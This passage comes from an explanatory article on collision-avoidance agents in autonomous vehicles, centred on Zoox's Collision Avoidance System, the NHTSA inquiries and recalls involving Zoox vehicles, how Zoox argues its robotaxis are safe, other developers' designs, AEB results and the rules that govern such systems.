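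The miss rate is hard to measure from road driving because no one can observe what would have happened without the agent. With the original policy and a 10% miss rate, a million kilometres would produce nine rescues, 100 false interventions and about one crash. The records would contain 109 interventions, without identifying the nine that prevented a crash. An engineer who counted them all as rescues would calculate a miss rate of 1% instead of 10%.

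Even with perfect labels, the miss rate is hard to measure because failures are rare. Engineers need around 100 failures to estimate a 10% miss rate to within about six percentage points. Collecting that many takes ten million kilometres of driving with the original policy and a billion with the better one. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would need almost 14 years to cover a billion kilometres. The developers would have updated the policy many times by then, and each update could change the miss rate.

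Testing the driving policy and the collision-avoidance agent separately takes far less driving than testing the pair, but it works only if the agent is tested on a fair sample of the failures that this particular policy produces. Terrosi and colleagues call the shortcut illusory for that reason. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the pair crashes less than once per 100 million km, engineers need about 300 million km without a crash. With separate tests, they need about 30 million km without a failure to show that the policy fails less than once per 10 million km, and 29 successful rescues in a row to show that the agent misses fewer than 10% of those failures. They then multiply the two rates.

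Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that statistical testing can't establish the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, and that experiments can't justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently at that level of reliability.

In closed-loop simulation, engineers can compare the pair with the driving policy alone by replaying the same failure with and without the collision-avoidance agent. They can also collect thousands of failures from the current policy and repeat the test after every update. The result depends on how realistic the simulated sensors and road users are, and if the policy and the agent both trained in the same simulator, the test may miss the same situations their training did.

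Road driving is better suited to checking the simulator and counting interventions. If nearly all interventions are false, as in the example, engineers can estimate the false-intervention rate to within about 20% from a million km of driving. That distance provides almost no information about how dangerous those interventions are. If one in 1,000 false interventions caused a crash, engineers would need about 100 million km to see ten such crashes.

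## What has been built, and what happened on the road?

Zoox, an Amazon-owned company, carries paying passengers in robotaxis that have no steering wheel or pedals. The vehicles have a driving policy, which Zoox calls the Main AI, and a dedicated collision-avoidance agent, which it calls the Collision Avoidance System.

### Zoox's Collision Avoidance System

In its safety case, the argument that its vehicle is safe enough to operate, Zoox (2026) describes the agent as an independent check. The Main AI plans a trajectory, and the agent uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the vehicle can safely follow it or whether to intervene.

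Most of the other public detail comes from job notices. According to Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), the agent is "parallel and complementary" to the Main AI. It uses raw sensor data to look for near-collisions with obstacles along the vehicle's intended path, and combines deep learning with interpretable geometric algorithms. A geometric algorithm might, for example, treat any cluster of laser returns above the road surface as an obstacle, even if it can't identify the object.

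Zoox's job posting *Director Collision Avoidance System* lists the agent's sensors as lidar, radar, cameras and long-wave infrared, which detects heat. The agent also receives the Main AI's planned trajectory. It has its own perception, planning and verification teams, and a second posting, *Manager, Motion Planning Collision Avoidance*, is for someone to lead its motion planning and control. Neither posting reports how well the agent performs.

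Two patent documents describe how such an agent could take over. In *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), the agent brakes as hard as possible if the estimated probability of a collision reaches a threshold. If the driving policy has failed, the agent stops gently and keeps watching for obstacles, ready to brake harder. From 50 km/h, a hard stop at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 48 metres and lasts nearly seven seconds, which gives traffic behind more time to react.

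The agent can recognise a failed driving policy without understanding the traffic. It checks whether signals have stopped arriving and whether the new trajectory differs sharply from the previous one, is physically impossible for the vehicle to follow, or crosses a surface where vehicles can't drive.

In the second document, King, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation*, make the agent the arbiter as well. The driving policy sends it two trajectories, one for continuing the trip and a contingency plan that might slow the vehicle down. The agent then works through its options in order:

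1. It accepts the main trajectory if that passes its checks.
2. Otherwise, it accepts the contingency plan if that passes.
3. If both fail, it tries a trajectory of its own.
4. If it finds no valid trajectory, the vehicle brakes at the maximum rate.

This lets the driving policy respond to the problem first, using its information about lanes and the route. It also reduces emergency stops, since the agent brakes at the maximum rate only when everything else has failed.

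Zoox filed both applications in 2018, so the system in its vehicles may work differently. The first application pairs a learned driving policy with an agent based on methods such as Kalman filters, which combine a prediction of an object's motion with each new measurement. The application describes this agent as simpler and easier to verify. The design seems to have changed since then, because the current agent also uses deep learning. Zoox therefore can't rely on the agent being simple enough to be free of faults, which Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a simple backup requires. The two systems may also share sensors, so a dirty or blinded sensor could affect both.

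Zoox's safety case, patents and job notices don't describe how the company trains the agent's learned parts, including whether it trains them with the Main AI, after it or separately. Zoox also hasn't published the thresholds it uses or how often the agent intervenes.

### The inquiry into unexpected braking

On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another motorcyclist rode up quickly between lanes and crossed behind a test vehicle from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist ran into the vehicle. Zoox gave this account to NHTSA. Both vehicles were Toyota Highlanders with a safety driver on board, and both motorcyclists had minor injuries.

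NHTSA investigated Zoox vehicles from 10 May 2024 to 31 March 2025 and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that their hard braking contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Before the inquiry closed, Zoox filed a recall of 258 vehicles, which it carried out by updating their software.

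NHTSA and Zoox both attribute the braking to the "ADS software" (automated driving system), and neither says whether the Main AI or the Collision Avoidance System gave the command. Zoox wrote in the recall that the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision", which would fit a false intervention by the Collision Avoidance System. But a driving policy also predicts where other road users will go, and can brake because it wrongly expects a collision. The motorcycle in San Francisco was behind the vehicle, whereas the job notices describe an agent that looks for obstacles along the path ahead. This is weak evidence that the Main AI gave the command.

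These crashes show the danger of braking harder than necessary, whichever system gave the command. Suppose a vehicle and a motorcycle behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h, and the rider takes one second to react before braking at 8 m/s². If the vehicle also brakes at 8 m/s², the rider needs a gap of 13.9 metres to avoid hitting it. If the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of 4 metres is enough. An agent that only has data about the road ahead can't account for this difference.

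Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024, and that neither had ever occurred on its driverless robotaxis. But the company had put temporary containment measures in place within a day of each crash. It lifted them for the test vehicles on 30 July and for the driverless fleet on 7 November, when each received the new software, so the months before those dates provide no evidence that the update worked. Zoox's preliminary view was that the problems were too rare and too minor to count as a safety defect, but it filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position.

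The regulator's summary doesn't give the number of hard-braking events Zoox reported or the distance the vehicles drove. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a false-intervention rate from the case or compare the old software with the new.

### Recalls for dangers the software missed

Later recalls concern the opposite error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* describes a car that edges out of a driveway and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the Zoox vehicle could predict with too much confidence that the car would continue into its lane. It could then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time when the car stayed where it was.

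The driving policy handles prediction and path planning, so the Main AI probably made the original mistake. A collision-avoidance agent with its own perception should be able to catch such a mistake, but at 64 km/h it has to start braking about 20 metres away to stop in time, even if it decelerates at 8 m/s². The published description doesn't mention the Collision Avoidance System, so it is unclear whether the agent failed to detect the danger, detected it too late, or would have handled it in most cases.

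Another recall concerned people lying on the ground right beside a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the vehicle could lose track of such a person and start moving again. The report mentions a "separate, parallel system" that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. This system may or may not be part of the Collision Avoidance System, but alerting staff to an impact does not prevent it. A severity measure based only on speed would underestimate this danger. The formula that Porav and Newman used gives a 0.1% chance of death at 2 km/h, although a vehicle can kill a person by rolling over them at that speed.

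In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA (2026). One robotaxi had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports. The recall again names the automated driving software as a whole.

Even a perfect collision-avoidance agent might not have prevented this. A vehicle can't collide with smoke, so smoke alone wouldn't trigger an agent that only predicts impacts. Its infrared sensor might even show that the road behind the smoke is clear. The driving policy has to recognise that the vehicle shouldn't enter a fire scene at all. Tsai and Hariri's simulations showed the same limit in a monitor that checked only driving safety.

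Some collisions also raise the question of when the agent's responsibility begins. On 17 January 2026, the driver of a parked car opened a door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi and injured a hand in the crash. Zoox said the robotaxi had identified the door and tried to avoid it, but that "contact was unavoidable". In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman questions such claims.

A crash that is unavoidable once the door opens may have been avoidable a few seconds earlier. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle needs 9.9 metres to stop from 40 km/h but only 4.4 metres from 25 km/h. Passing parked cars more slowly, or further away, would leave the agent more room. The driving policy usually makes those choices, so investigators who examine only the agent's response would overlook them.

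### How Zoox decides that its vehicles are safe enough

Zoox's main safety measure is the number of miles it expects its vehicles to drive per collision, per injury and per death. Zoox adds up the risks from its driving software, vehicle hardware and operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Before releasing a safety-relevant change, it checks the total against a target based on human crash data for similar roads.

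Zoox estimates the risk from its driving software largely through simulation. An optimiser searches for conditions in which a collision is likely, and engineers weight the results by how often the fleet meets those conditions. For example, if one in ten simulated versions of a conflict ends in a crash, and the fleet meets that conflict once every million miles, the conflict adds one expected crash per ten million miles. Zoox also replays recorded drives through new software and stages some situations on closed tracks.

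A rare emergency has little effect on such a total, even if the vehicle handles it badly. Zoox therefore keeps a separate set of simulated collision-avoidance tests, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a typical human driver. Like the similar Waymo method that Kusano and colleagues describe, these tests assess the whole vehicle, so they don't measure how much the agent contributed.

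Zoox relies on analysis partly because its robotaxi has no controls for a safety driver, although it first tests new software in converted cars with human drivers. A Zoox vice president told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026) that three million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance is enough to test predictions about minor collisions but far too short to test predictions about fatal ones. Three million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that deaths occur less than once per million miles, while American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles.

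The Next Web notes that Zoox hasn't published its estimated crash rates or said how much safer than a human its vehicles have to be. NHTSA had recorded 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, but that count can't replace the missing figures because it doesn't separate collisions that other drivers caused from those in which the software made a mistake. Axios stresses that the safety case is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

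The most useful addition would be results from the same tests run with the Collision Avoidance System on and off. They would show how many crashes it prevents and how many it causes.

### How other developers divide the work

Mobileye, whose engineers devised the RSS distance rule, uses separate systems to judge a plan and to replace it. The primary system proposes a plan, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. The guardian therefore doesn't need to be able to drive the car.

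This arrangement can tolerate any single failure. If the primary proposes a dangerous plan, the guardian can reject it. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good plan, the vehicle follows the fallback, which should also be safe. Suppose the primary proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 decisions, and the guardian accepts one in 100 of those. Suppose also that the guardian rejects one good plan in 1,000, and that one in 100 of the fallback's plans is dangerous. If all these failures are independent, the vehicle follows a dangerous plan about three times in 100,000 decisions. A third of that risk comes from the guardian's false alarms, so the fallback has to be good even if the guardian catches every dangerous plan. The risk is higher if all three systems tend to fail in the same situations.

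NVIDIA pairs a learned driving model with a conventional safety stack. The conventional stack has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, which makes it easier to inspect than a single large network. This pairing is close to the Simplex architecture, although a full driving stack is far more complex than the controllers Simplex was designed for.

Huawei instead describes a separate safety network in its driver-assistance system, so the second decision-maker is learned. A human driver remains responsible for the vehicle and may be able to prevent a crash if both networks fail, so the safety record of such a system is a poor guide to how its networks would perform in a robotaxi.

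### What ordinary cars show

AEB has a much longer record. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, compared the crash rates of cars with and without AEB. In results released in 2025, AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

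False activations remain a problem in ordinary cars as well as in the Freightliner trucks that NHTSA is investigating. In April 2024, the agency expanded its inquiry into Honda cars that braked with no obstacle ahead, bringing the total to about three million vehicles. That total is the number of vehicles that might have the problem, not a measure of how often they brake unnecessarily. Complaints undercount false activations because drivers have little reason to report brief, harmless ones.

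These results show that a simple second system can prevent many crashes across millions of vehicles, but the results apply only partly to robotaxis. Human drivers often crash because they are looking away, and AEB works well in those cases because its sensors still monitor the road. A driving policy doesn't get distracted, but it may misinterpret an unusual scene, which may be hard for the collision-avoidance agent too. Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that an agent prevented a smaller share of crashes as the driving policy improved.

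AEB designers can also leave difficult cases to the driver. If the evidence for an obstacle is weak, the system can wait to brake, because the driver will probably see the obstacle. If the system brakes by mistake, the driver can often override it with the accelerator. A robotaxi has no driver, so its agent has to act on weaker evidence and correct its own mistakes.

### What the rules require

According to Axios, the United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so companies largely decide when their vehicles are ready. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate them and seek a recall. The regulator therefore usually deals with a faulty collision-avoidance agent after it has contributed to a crash. Zoox needed an exemption from the ordinary vehicle standards because they require controls for a human driver.

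The 2024 AEB rule is more specific. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule also tests for false activations by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars. In these tests, AEB may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s². An agent that brakes at every sign of danger would fail, but the two tests cover very few of the causes of false interventions on real roads. The rule takes effect in September 2029, or two years later if NHTSA adopts its proposed delay.

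The European Union has required AEB on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. The requirement to detect pedestrians and cyclists took effect two years later in each case, so it has applied to all new cars since July 2026.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver is free to do something else. A collision counts as imminent if the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system must then perform an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary and steering around the obstacle where appropriate. It must continue until the danger has passed or the driver takes over.

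Ignoring delays, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 12.1 metres if it brakes fully, at 8 m/s². Under the regulation, a stationary obstacle therefore becomes an emergency 7.2 metres before the car must brake fully to stop in time. The car covers that distance in about half a second.

The EU has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since September 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, so it may not favour a younger person over an older one. This settles a small part of the question that Porav and Newman left open, but not whether the agent should expose one person to a high risk or several people to a lower one.

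Both regulations set requirements for the automated driving system as a whole. A manufacturer can meet them with a single driving policy or with a separate collision-avoidance agent, as long as it convinces the approval authority that the complete system is safe.
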